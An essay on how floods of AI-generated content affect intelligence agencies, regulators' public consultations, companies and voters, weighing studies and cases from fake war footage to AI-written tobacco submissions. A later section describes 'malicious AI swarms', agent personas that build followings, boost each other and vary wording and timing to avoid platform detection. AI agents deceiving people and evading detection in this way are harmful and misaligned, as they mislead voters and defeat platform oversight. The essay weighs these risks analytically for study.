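At least one fake video reached the American president. Donald Trump saw footage of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln burning and, according to Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, called his generals to ask, "What's with the Abraham Lincoln? Looks like it's on fire." They told him it was fake. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) reports that Trump called the episode his "first glimpse of AI". The video took up some of his and his generals' time during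 a war, but there is no sign that it affected an order.

The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports a similar case from December 2025, in which an unnamed African leader believed an AI-generated video of a military coup in France and sent it to Emmanuel Macron, the president supposedly deposed. In both cases, the leader settled the matter by contacting someone who was bound to know. Analysts cannot settle a claim about a hidden missile unit or the mood in a foreign army this way.

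No public account from the Iran war identifies an official intelligence assessment that changed because of a fake, or a true report that an agency missed while it was checking fakes. Such cases could exist without being public, since agencies keep their assessments secret and would have little reason to publicize these errors. Daniel and colleagues also point out that the effect of deception is very hard to isolate even when historians have the files, because the target might have been just as confused without it.

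### Sources that are harder to forge

Agencies also have satellites, intercepted communications and informants, which most fact-checkers lack. A deceiver can mislead analysts through any of these sources, but doing so usually takes more work than uploading a file.

| Source | What a deceiver has to do |
|---|---|
| Public posts, photographs and video | Generate a file and publish it |
| Satellite pictures circulating online | Alter an old picture |
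| Pictures from an agency's own or hired satellites | Build decoys or hide equipment on the ground |
| Intercepted communications | Stage conversations or radio traffic on a channel the agency monitors |
| Human sources | Turn an informant, or plant a false one |

Direct access to a satellite makes some checks simple. Chopra reports that when pictures appeared online of a fire at the main civilian terminal of Niamey airport in Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to help confirm that they were fake. During the Iran war, outsiders had less access to such images. Planet Labs lengthened the delay on its high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. DW reports that satellite companies restricted access to prevent their images from being used for targeting, and that fabricated images helped fill the gap. The restrictions deprived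 journalists and independent researchers of one of their best checks, but did not affect governments' access to images from their own satellites.

Sources under an agency's control aren't always trustworthy. The Allied deceptions of 1944 worked largely through German agents and simulated troop concentrations. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi informant known as Curveball invented mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States repeated the story at the United Nations. German intelligence controlled access to Curveball, so American analysts relied on interviews they had not conducted.

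AI makes the deceptions in the first two rows of the table much easier, but most of the others are about as hard as before because a deceiver still has to put a physical decoy, such as an inflatable tank, in a field. Intercepts may be an exception, since cloned voices could make it much easier to stage a conversation on a telephone line that the deceiver knows an enemy is tapping.

How much this protects analysts depends on what they want to know. Satellites and intercepts can help locate an armoured division, but they are much less useful for judging what the people of a city think of a militia. For that, military planners rely heavily on social media and local news. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues that the US military should instead use regular, structured reports from soldiers and researchers on the ground. Such reports would be hard to forge in bulk, but they are slow,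 expensive and sometimes dangerous to gather. They may be impossible to gather inside a closed country such as Iran, which is one reason open-source investigators turned to satellite pictures.

### How worried agencies should be

Krohley, who runs a consultancy, considers AI-generated content an "existential challenge" to the military's use of open sources. He says AI agents can each run thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting material will enter the software American forces use to plan operations. Commanders would then see detailed, convincing displays based partly on events that never happened. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) reports a similar warning from the leader of US special operations forces. Both warnings are forecasts from experienced people, neither of whom identifies an operation that has already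 gone wrong this way.

The usual reply is that agencies have always faced deception and collected more than they could read. The analysts Wohlstetter studied were already short of attention in 1941, and experts can disagree badly over real evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* recounts how teams from major newsrooms and independent organisations analysed genuine footage after the October 2023 explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza. Some contradicted each other, and several had to correct or amend their work.

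Long experience of deception hasn't made intelligence agencies good at resisting it. Daniel and colleagues found that deceptions almost always benefited the side that attempted them, even though many things could go wrong. The effort each deception required has limited their use, but AI has removed much of that effort for public text and pictures.

Fakes are probably less dangerous when they concern military facts that an agency can check with its own sensors. They are probably more dangerous when a warning appears first in public posts and there is little time, or when analysts are trying to judge opinion in places they can't visit. Smaller governments that depend on commercial and public sources are more vulnerable than the United States.

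Little of this evidence comes from studies of working analysts. Ihme notes in Small Wars Journal that no peer-reviewed research examines when AI increases the mental load of open-source work, so the article relies on studies of attention during repetitive tasks. The handicappers were not under attack, and the security-alert experiments described earlier used a different task. Researchers could test the effect by giving two groups of analysts the same case file, adding a few hundred fakes to one copy, and comparing how long the groups took and how many genuine warnings they found. If an agency has run such a test, it has not published the results.

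## Executives and officials: floods aimed at people who must respond

Executives and officials frequently have to respond to whatever arrives, whereas a fact-checker can leave a claim alone and an intelligence analyst can often wait for better evidence. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it has to consider the public's comments and answer the significant ones, or a court may overturn the rule. British public bodies normally have 20 working days to answer a freedom-of-information request. No law requires a company to answer an angry crowd online, but its share price may fall while executives decide what to do.

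Executives and officials read little of the incoming material themselves. Their staff read it and pass on a summary, which often includes a count of how many people are for and against. A flood can delay the decision by using up the staff's time, distort the count, or alarm the executive or official into deciding before the staff have finished checking.

A few messages can be enough to cause delay. In *Killer Apps*, Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite a real business email requesting documents about a power plant. The new version changed names and dates and asked for two more sets of documents, including five years of safety reports. The recipient would have had a lot of extra work and little reason to suspect sabotage. Feldman and colleagues consider executives prime targets for such attacks, but they knew of no case of anyone deliberately carrying one out. They didn't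 test whether the altered email slowed anyone down. An attacker would also have to intercept the company's mail first.

### What overload does to decisions

Studies of information overload often find that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. That point depends on the task and the person, and people may not notice when they have passed it. In a field study published in 1980, the organisational researcher Charles O'Reilly found that people who reported more overload were more satisfied but performed worse. This resembles the horse-race handicappers, whose confidence rose while their accuracy did not. O'Reilly's result is only a correlation, and people who struggle with their jobs may be more likely to feel overloaded.

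A more recent study measured how managers' decisions change when AI makes every submission look good. Cui, Dias and Ye, economists at Yale, examined 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short projects. The site had introduced a tool that writes letters tailored to each job. Narayanan summarises the results in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%, which implies that it had been about 7%. But the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, because a tailored letter no longer showed the applicant's effort.

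Employers began to rely more on applicants' work history, which is sensible but favours people who already have one on the site. The results don't show whether employers ended up hiring worse workers.

### The letters experiment

Legislators also treat effort as a signal. A constituent who takes the time to write probably cares about the issue, so an office can learn from its mail what matters to constituents without conducting a poll. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a language model could imitate such letters. They published the study in 2023 and described it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

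Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner used these as examples for GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, which wrote new ones. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between human-written and AI-written ones, so each legislator received four or five emails.

Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* that lawmakers replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, a small but statistically significant difference. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. The AI-written emails got slightly more replies on education, though that could have been chance. They got fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by up to about four percentage points.

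A reply is an imperfect sign that an office believed a letter was genuine. Staff may send a standard acknowledgement without reading closely, and more than 80% of both the human-written and the AI-written emails got no reply. The experiment is also weak evidence about overload, because four or five emails don't strain an office. It does show that fake letters use up staff time. If half the emails were AI-written, legislators' offices replied to about 2,500 of those.

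Some legislators spotted fakes. In one letter, "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. Others lacked any local detail, and some legislators with very small districts recognized fakes because the sender's name was unfamiliar. A few letters, especially right-wing ones about guns, made inconsistent arguments. Current models rarely make such mistakes, and anyone can ask them to mention a local road or school. An office can still check whether the sender lives in the district, but that takes longer than noticing a strange sentence.

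Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings and less on the volume of mail. This would make a flood less useful to its sender, but honest people who write letters would also lose some influence.

### Public comments and records requests

Large floods of comments and requests were possible before generative AI, and in some recent cases the part AI played is unclear.

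| Flood | Size | Part that AI played |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on US internet rules, 2017 | 21.7 million comments | None: the senders used scripts and copied text |
| Requests for US voting records, 2022 | Requests to election offices in many states | None needed: organisers circulated wording to copy |
| UK consultation on vaping, 2023 | 90,835 responses flagged as fake | No evidence of generative AI |
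| Emails about gas heaters in Southern California, 2025 | More than 20,000 | The platform advertises AI, but how the campaign used it is unclear |
| EU consultation on tobacco law, 2026 | More than 80,000 responses | A detector judged 35% of those analysed to be wholly AI-written |

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality", the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. A campaign for repeal generated over 8 million comments, and one student who opposed repeal used a script to submit about 7 million. New York's attorney general later penalized companies that had supplied comments in the names of fake and dead people (Techdirt, *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine*, 2023). Kreps and Kriner themselves describe much simpler methods than the language models to which Blackwood attributes the flood. Only 6% of the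 comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total.

Copying made the manipulation easy to detect and many of the texts easy to set aside. Even so, 6% of the 21.7 million texts, or 1.3 million, were different. If AI had reworded the copies, nearly all 21.7 million might have been different.

US law gives agencies some protection against floods of comments that misrepresent public opinion. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), two former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of the arguments matters, so a thousand comments making the same argument need only one answer. Marcum and Paine also found that few proposals attract 100,000 or more comments. But they warn that high totals can hide the few comments containing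 information that would improve a rule.

Reporters and politicians still pay attention to the total number of comments on a proposal, and for a while anyone could raise it without writing more comments. The government website regulations.gov let a person who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. News reports had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. In September 2026, the agency that runs the site removed the question about how many people a file represented.

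A flood of fraudulent responses could have reversed the apparent result of the British vaping consultation. The health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that if the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. Without the flagged responses, 79.6% supported them.

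The fake responses contained only multiple-choice answers, so a simple script could have produced them, though some headlines blamed "AI bots". Nearly all answered just three questions. The department noticed that many were duplicates, sent rapidly from a small number of internet addresses, with answers that did not fit the route a person would take through the form. It excluded the fakes, leaving nearly 28,000 responses according to the UK government's official response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, and the ban went ahead.

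Outsiders cannot check much of this. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the research that uncovered the figures, but Bot Mutiny notes that the researchers could not verify the department's classification or identify the sender. The case is good evidence both that a flood can reverse an apparent majority and that officials can stop a crude flood.

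#### Gas heaters in Southern California

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have added fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The emails may have influenced the vote, though how much is uncertain.

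The district's staff suspected that some of the emails were not genuine. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that they contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Only five answered, and three had not sent a comment. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be from about 15% to 95%. The district did not conclude that AI had written the messages, and Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* describes the district's efforts to verify the emails as inconclusive.

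The claim that the emails decided the vote comes partly from Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, who had a commercial interest in making it. He said CiviClick made "a massive difference", but Futurism notes that he said this in a sponsored interview. Unnamed agency insiders also thought the emails had influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the rules passed, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and about 250 people attended the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The vote was 7–5, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie and even a small effect could have mattered, but nobody has shown that the emails had any effect.

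Further north, the Bay Area's air regulator received emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign* (2026) quotes campaigners who say residents found emails sent in their names that they had not written or authorised. If so, those emails made false claims about who supports what, even if their arguments were accurate. A regulator can check this only by contacting the supposed senders, and about 3% of the people the Southern California district contacted replied.

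Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have written. Such screening could exclude people who used AI to express their own views.

#### A tobacco company's writing tool

In 2026, the European Commission asked for views on stricter tobacco laws and received more than 80,000 responses in a month. Journalists at the Dutch outlets NOS and Pointer ran 65,000 of them through Pangram, an AI detector. NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions* (2026) reports that 35% were very likely written entirely by AI, and that the share was 71% among the 786 Dutch responses.

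Many of the responses came from a tool that Philip Morris International advertised on posters in tobacco shops. Users answered questions about their habits and opinions, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. It offered 12 "important aspects" to choose from, 11 of which led to arguments against stricter rules. Of the 370 Dutch responses that the journalists confidently linked to the tool, six supported tighter regulation. When the journalists tested the tool, it often added arguments that the user had not selected.

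Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it. In *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, Torbidoni (2026) quotes the company accusing anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens. The people who sent the responses were probably real, and many smokers would oppose stricter rules without prompting. But the number of responses doesn't show how many senders held the specific views in the text. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of organised campaign from people using a chatbot to word their own opinion, although AI detectors can't identify which of the two a response came from.

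A Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), states that British American Tobacco used a similar tool. DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded Philip Morris, but for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising.

The flood may also have harmed people who wrote their own responses. Beckett, in *A story of two consultations*, complains that the Commission's summary covered a separate questionnaire and left out all 82,087 free-text responses. Beckett campaigns for vaping products and has an interest in the outcome, and the article doesn't establish that AI was the reason for the omission. If it was, the AI-written responses kept human-written ones out of the summary. About 42,000 of the responses the journalists analysed were not judged wholly AI-written.

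#### Requests for records

An official can set a comment aside after considering it, but a request for records requires someone to find the documents, remove private information and reply by a deadline. Narayanan lists freedom-of-information requests among 50 kinds of submission that AI has made nearly effortless, but there seems to be much less public evidence of AI's effect on them than on comments.

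The best-known flood of requests to election offices happened without AI. In August 2022 Mike Lindell, a businessman who promoted false claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, urged followers to request "cast vote records", which list how voting machines read each ballot. Offices across the United States received waves of nearly identical requests while preparing for the November elections. Some requests complicated plans to dispose of 2020 election records, which federal law required offices to keep for 22 months, a period that was about to end.

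Many local election offices have only a few employees. Suppose an office with two full-time staff receives 100 records requests and each takes three hours. The work takes 300 hours, or nearly four weeks if they do nothing else. When the requests all ask for the same record, the office can save time by preparing it once and sending everyone the same answer. It couldn't do this if people used AI to vary their requests. Requesters may have no bad intentions, and the office generally can't refuse a request because it suspects that they do.

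*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI. The bureau forwards complaints to companies, which normally have 15 days to respond. Many of the complaints may be justified, and AI may have helped people who would otherwise have given up. The total alone doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI rather than other causes, such as firms that file complaints for clients.

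### Companies under pressure to act quickly

#### The Cracker Barrel logo

In August 2025 Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, replaced its logo of a man leaning on a barrel with plain lettering. Many people complained online that the company was abandoning its traditions. Its shares fell about 7% on 21 August. Donald Trump urged the company to restore the old logo, and it did so on 26 August.

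PeakMetrics, which monitors online discussion for clients, later flagged 44.5% of about 52,000 posts on X from the first day of the uproar as likely bot activity. Among posts calling for a boycott, the figure was 49%. Cyabra, which sells software for finding fake accounts, estimated that 21% of the profiles in its sample were fake. The estimates could both be right, because PeakMetrics counted posts while Cyabra counted profiles, and one automated account can post hundreds of times.

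Neither company could observe who was operating an account. Detection software flags accounts as automated based on signs such as repeated wording and very frequent posting, but angry people copying a slogan can show the same signs. To judge the estimates, an outsider would need to know how often the software misclassifies such people as bots. Both companies also sell the service that an executive worried by the estimates would buy. Even a real bot may not use generative AI, since a script can repost a slogan.

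Even if the estimates are right, more than half of the posts came from people. Cracker Barrel later reported that customer visits fell by about 8% after the change. Bots may have made the anger look larger and hurried the decision, but the company also faced lost sales and criticism from the president, and it might have made the same decision without any fake posts.

#### The Pentagon picture

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts spread a picture, probably AI-generated, of smoke rising beside a building they identified as the Pentagon. One account had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link to Bloomberg News. Share prices then fell briefly, and Feldman and colleagues cite the fall as an early example of harm from generated images.

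The Dow Jones index fell by about 80 points, roughly 0.25%, between 10:06 and 10:10, and had recovered by 10:13. The broader S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% at its lowest. Prices had already recovered when the local fire department publicly denied the explosion at about 10:27. By then traders could find plenty of evidence against the picture, since a real explosion at the Pentagon would have had thousands of witnesses.

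Markets often move by a quarter of a per cent for no obvious reason, but the timing makes the picture a likely cause. Anyone who sold at the bottom and bought back a few minutes later lost money, and someone who knew the picture was coming could have profited. This was one image rather than a flood, and it worked because some traders, or their software, acted before anyone had checked. A company whose factory appeared in such a picture might find it harder to refute, because far fewer people could immediately say that nothing had happened.

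#### Rumours about a bank

Bank customers have a good reason to withdraw their money before checking a rumour that their bank is failing. They lose little if the rumour is false, but if it is true and they wait, they may lose a lot, or at least lose access to their money for a time. If enough customers reason this way, even a false rumour can leave a bank short of cash.

In February 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of how AI could exploit this. They used AI to create false headlines and jokes suggesting that customers' money was unsafe, and showed them to 500 UK bank customers. About a third then said they were "extremely likely" to move their money, and another 27% said they were "somewhat likely".

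The study estimated that £10 spent on social media advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits. The calculation combined those answers with average bank balances, advertising prices and the number of people who might see an advertisement. The result depends heavily on the answers. Suppose £10 buys 1,000 views. If 60% of viewers each moved about £1,700, the total would be about £1 million. If only 1% moved that amount, the total would be about £17,000.

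One per cent may be closer to what people would do. Researchers had asked the participants to look at the material, whereas most people scroll past an advertisement. Moving money also takes some effort, and a customer may first look for news or remember that insurance covers the deposit. The study measured stated intentions, not behaviour.

People have acted on false rumours about banks, however. In May 2019, WhatsApp messages claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to fail, and customers queued at branches in west London to collect their valuables. The bank had recently disclosed a serious accounting error, which made the rumour more believable. The rumour spread without AI, and the bank survived. An executive facing such a rumour has to decide within hours whether to deny it publicly, which may reassure customers or spread it further.

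### Reports from inside the organisation

A manager's own staff can also produce more than the manager can check. Bernoff, in *How the AI content deluge will make decisions harder*, calls this a "read-write imbalance". Writing a long report used to require gathering data and thinking about it, which limited how many reports a company produced. Now an inexperienced employee can generate one in minutes, with the usual charts and recommendations, and the reader has to judge whether the analysis is any good. Bernoff expects exhausted managers to make more mistakes, but concedes that no one had yet admitted making a bad decision because of an AI-written report.

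Consultants' reports can cause the same problem. In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a A$440,000 report that contained references AI had invented. The government published the report without noticing the invented references, and a university researcher found them afterwards. The department maintained that the errors didn't affect the recommendations, and no bad decision is known to have resulted.

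The most widely quoted survey on the subject appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, asked 1,150 American office workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. About 40% had received some in the past month, and they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. The researchers estimated the cost of that time at $186 a month per affected worker, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

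Those figures depend on what people remembered and on their guesses about who had used AI. A recipient can't reliably tell whether a dull, padded report came from a chatbot or a tired colleague, and a survey question that contains a memorable insult may encourage people to apply it. The figures also aren't compared with the time workers spent on bad reports before AI, and the $9 million estimate doesn't subtract the hours that writers saved. Those savings may exceed the time readers lose, but the writers get the benefit while someone else, often a manager with a decision to make, does the checking.

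## Voters and elections

Unlike officials, voters don't have to respond to anything. They can ignore almost every campaign claim, choose a candidate out of party loyalty or a view of the economy, and still vote sensibly. But a flood of AI-generated content could affect them in four ways. They might believe some of the falsehoods, start to doubt true reports, stop following the news, or follow it and still miss a fact they needed, such as a change of polling place the day before the vote.

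A flood may make people more likely to believe a falsehood by leaving them less time to think about each item.

### Judging headlines in a hurry

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested how people judge headlines when they have little time to think. They recruited 1,012 people online and showed each 16 headlines that had circulated on social media. Half were true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. About 600 participants judged every headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds to say whether it was accurate, while remembering a pattern of five dots on a grid. They then saw it again with no time limit and nothing to remember. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, at their own pace.

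When people had time to reconsider, they accepted fewer false headlines and barely changed their minds about true ones. The regression results imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third, so if 30% of people accepted one in a hurry, about 23% would accept it on reflection. The improvement was similar whether or not a headline suited a person's politics, which contradicts the theory that people use reflection mainly to defend their own side.

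Rushed participants were also less likely than the group that answered once to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

This experiment varied how much time people had, not how many falsehoods they saw. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian came closer to testing a flood in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (2024). In two experiments with 2,735 Americans, they varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83%. People who saw more false headlines were no worse at telling true from false, but they trusted the news less and became more overconfident in their own judgment.

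Tiredness may matter more than the share of fakes. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked 504 people to judge short pieces of news text, some written by people and some by older language models. Accuracy at spotting fake news was 71.2% over the first ten items and 60.9% over items 21 to 30. But participants made only 2,438 judgments in total, fewer than five each on average, so at most a fifth of them can have reached item 21. The lower figure comes only from this group, who may have been worse at the task from the start. Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory and recommend a test that follows each person over time.

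### Doubting true reports

Warnings about misinformation can make people doubt accurate information too. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants in six groups each saw a realistic social media post containing a fact-check, advice on judging news, or a report about misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of true and false political claims.

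Almost all the interventions reduced belief in the false claims, but most also reduced belief in the true ones. The effects were clearest in the United States and Poland, and mostly too small to be statistically significant in Hong Kong. Hoes and colleagues designed three of the six posts to avoid this side effect, for instance with tips on spotting bias rather than fake news, but these generally had it too.

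The side effect matters because most of the news people see is true. Suppose a voter sees 95 true reports and five false ones, and a warning makes the voter five percentage points less likely to believe each of them. On average, the voter will reject about five more true reports but only 0.25 more false ones. A warning may reduce belief in false reports more than in true ones, but the reduction would have to be 19 times as large for the two numbers to match.

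Participants rated the claims soon after seeing the posts, so the experiments don't show how long the scepticism lasts. The experiments also tested warnings about falsehoods, not the falsehoods themselves. A flood would probably bring more of both, since journalists and fact-checkers would respond with warnings.

Politicians can use this scepticism to dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Donald Trump tried to do this in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there.

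In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such claims work, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real misconduct by a politician, then read an invented response. In some versions the politician said misinformation was everywhere and people couldn't know what to believe. In others the politician accused opponents of spreading lies and called on supporters to rally against them. Both responses raised support among both the politician's supporters and opponents, and did so more than apologising or staying silent.

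False denials worked when participants had read about the misconduct but largely failed when they had seen it on video. The denials didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap to make, so false denials of video evidence may work better now. The experiments also didn't vary how many fakes participants had seen, so they don't show that a flood of fakes makes false denials more effective.

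### Giving up on the news

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that about 40% of people surveyed across nearly 50 countries say they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. About three in ten of those who avoid it said the amount of news wore them out, but more cited its effect on their mood. The increase also began well before ChatGPT was released.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) predict that AI spam and mutual suspicion could drive people out of public discussion or into private groups. They add that platforms could limit this withdrawal, since they make money from users' attention and so have a reason to intervene before many people leave. However, platforms would probably reduce the spam only enough to keep users engaged.

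Some people respond to fakes by turning to a news source they already know. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Randomly chosen readers saw how hard it was to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. They trusted the news slightly less afterward, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but their daily visits to its website and app rose by 2.5% in the short term. Five months later, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions than in the comparison group.

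These people already read a respected newspaper. Someone who gets most political news from a video feed may have no obvious source to turn to, and the experiment doesn't show what such a person would do.

### Distracting people without lying to them

A government can also flood people with material it doesn't need them to believe. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails contained 43,757 posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens. From these, the researchers estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide.

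Most of the posts praised China, its revolutionary history or local officials. They hardly ever argued with the government's critics, though many people had assumed they did. They appeared in sudden bursts, often when the authorities might have feared protests, such as after riots in Xinjiang in 2013. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the aim was to change the subject.

This is close to a volume flood, but it involves little verification, because readers don't need to check whether a stranger loves China. The researchers inferred the purpose from the posts' content and timing, and did not measure whether readers were distracted. They also extrapolated the national total from one district. The Chinese government can delete the posts it wants people to forget, while a foreign campaign aimed at American or German voters has to compete with everything else they see.

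The workers wrote these posts by hand. A language model could now write them all, so a party or government would no longer need a large workforce to bury an awkward story.

### The argument that supply was never the problem

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, they say, and most people saw few of them. A small group consumes most misinformation, often because they are strongly partisan or distrust mainstream institutions. These people could already find as much as they wanted, so if demand stays the same, additional misinformation will mostly go unread.

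They also doubt that better fakes would make much difference. Someone who wants to believe a story will accept a crude picture or an old video with a new caption, and skilled forgers could already use photo-editing software. Tailoring messages to individuals probably also adds little, because political messages rarely persuade people much, and the sender still has to get each person to read their message.

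Schroeder and colleagues recount that, during the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, an organisation that ran fake accounts. Researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined individual cases that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would cost to make without AI. It was usually no more than a few hundred dollars, the price of hiring an actor or someone skilled with editing software.

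WIRED's collection wasn't a random sample, so its share of harmless deepfakes, about half, may not hold for election deepfakes in general. The cost comparison is also more convincing for one fake than for many. At $200 each, a thousand different videos would cost $200,000 to make by hand, compared with less than $1,000 for short clips at late-2025 AI prices. A foreign government could afford to make them by hand, but a local activist or a fraudster probably couldn't.

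#### What AI swarms might change

Schroeder and colleagues accept that earlier campaigns had little measurable effect, but argue that AI could also change how falsehoods spread and how popular they appear. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different styles, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

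One operator could run thousands of these personas. They might first join groups about football or parenting and gain followers. Later they could introduce a political claim in each group's own language, "like" each other's posts so that the platform shows them to more people, and drop any version that attracts little interest. Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour, but a swarm could vary its wording and posting times to avoid detection.

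People who saw the claim in several groups might think that many unconnected people had reached the same view, and a voter is much less likely than an intelligence analyst to trace the claim to one origin. Voters might also change their opinions just to match what they think people like them believe.

The two sides agree about much of the evidence but differ over what AI will change. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument holds only if attention remains hard to win, even for AI accounts that spend months being friendly and helpful, and if most people continue to encounter falsehoods mainly by looking for them. Their argument is also mostly about what people believe, but a flood of AI-generated content could bury a true report without persuading anyone, and a study of who reads false news would not detect this.

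The scenario Schroeder and colleagues describe depends on more conditions. The swarm's agents have to evade detection and attract real followers, readers have to take the agents' apparent agreement seriously, and any change of opinion has to be large enough to affect votes. The paper doesn't report a case in which all of this happened, and it describes the harms as conditional on how platforms and governments respond. People might also become more sceptical of strangers online and rely more on established news outlets.

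The sceptics have better evidence about past elections, but the 2016 campaign used paid human workers, so its results can't establish what adaptive agents could achieve. The most useful new evidence would be how many real followers AI-run accounts gain and keep. Platforms are best placed to measure this, but they have little incentive to publish the results because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures they show advertisers.

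### The elections of 2025 and 2026

By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm campaign. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, puts spending on them at more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. The project thinks the 2026 figure is almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reports that the vast majority came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

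The advertisements averaged more than $600,000 each. A campaign can generate half a minute of video for a tiny fraction of that, so most of the money presumably paid for reaching voters. Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect this to remain expensive even when content is cheap to make. The 220 advertisements were also hardly a flood, since a fact-checking desk could have examined every one.

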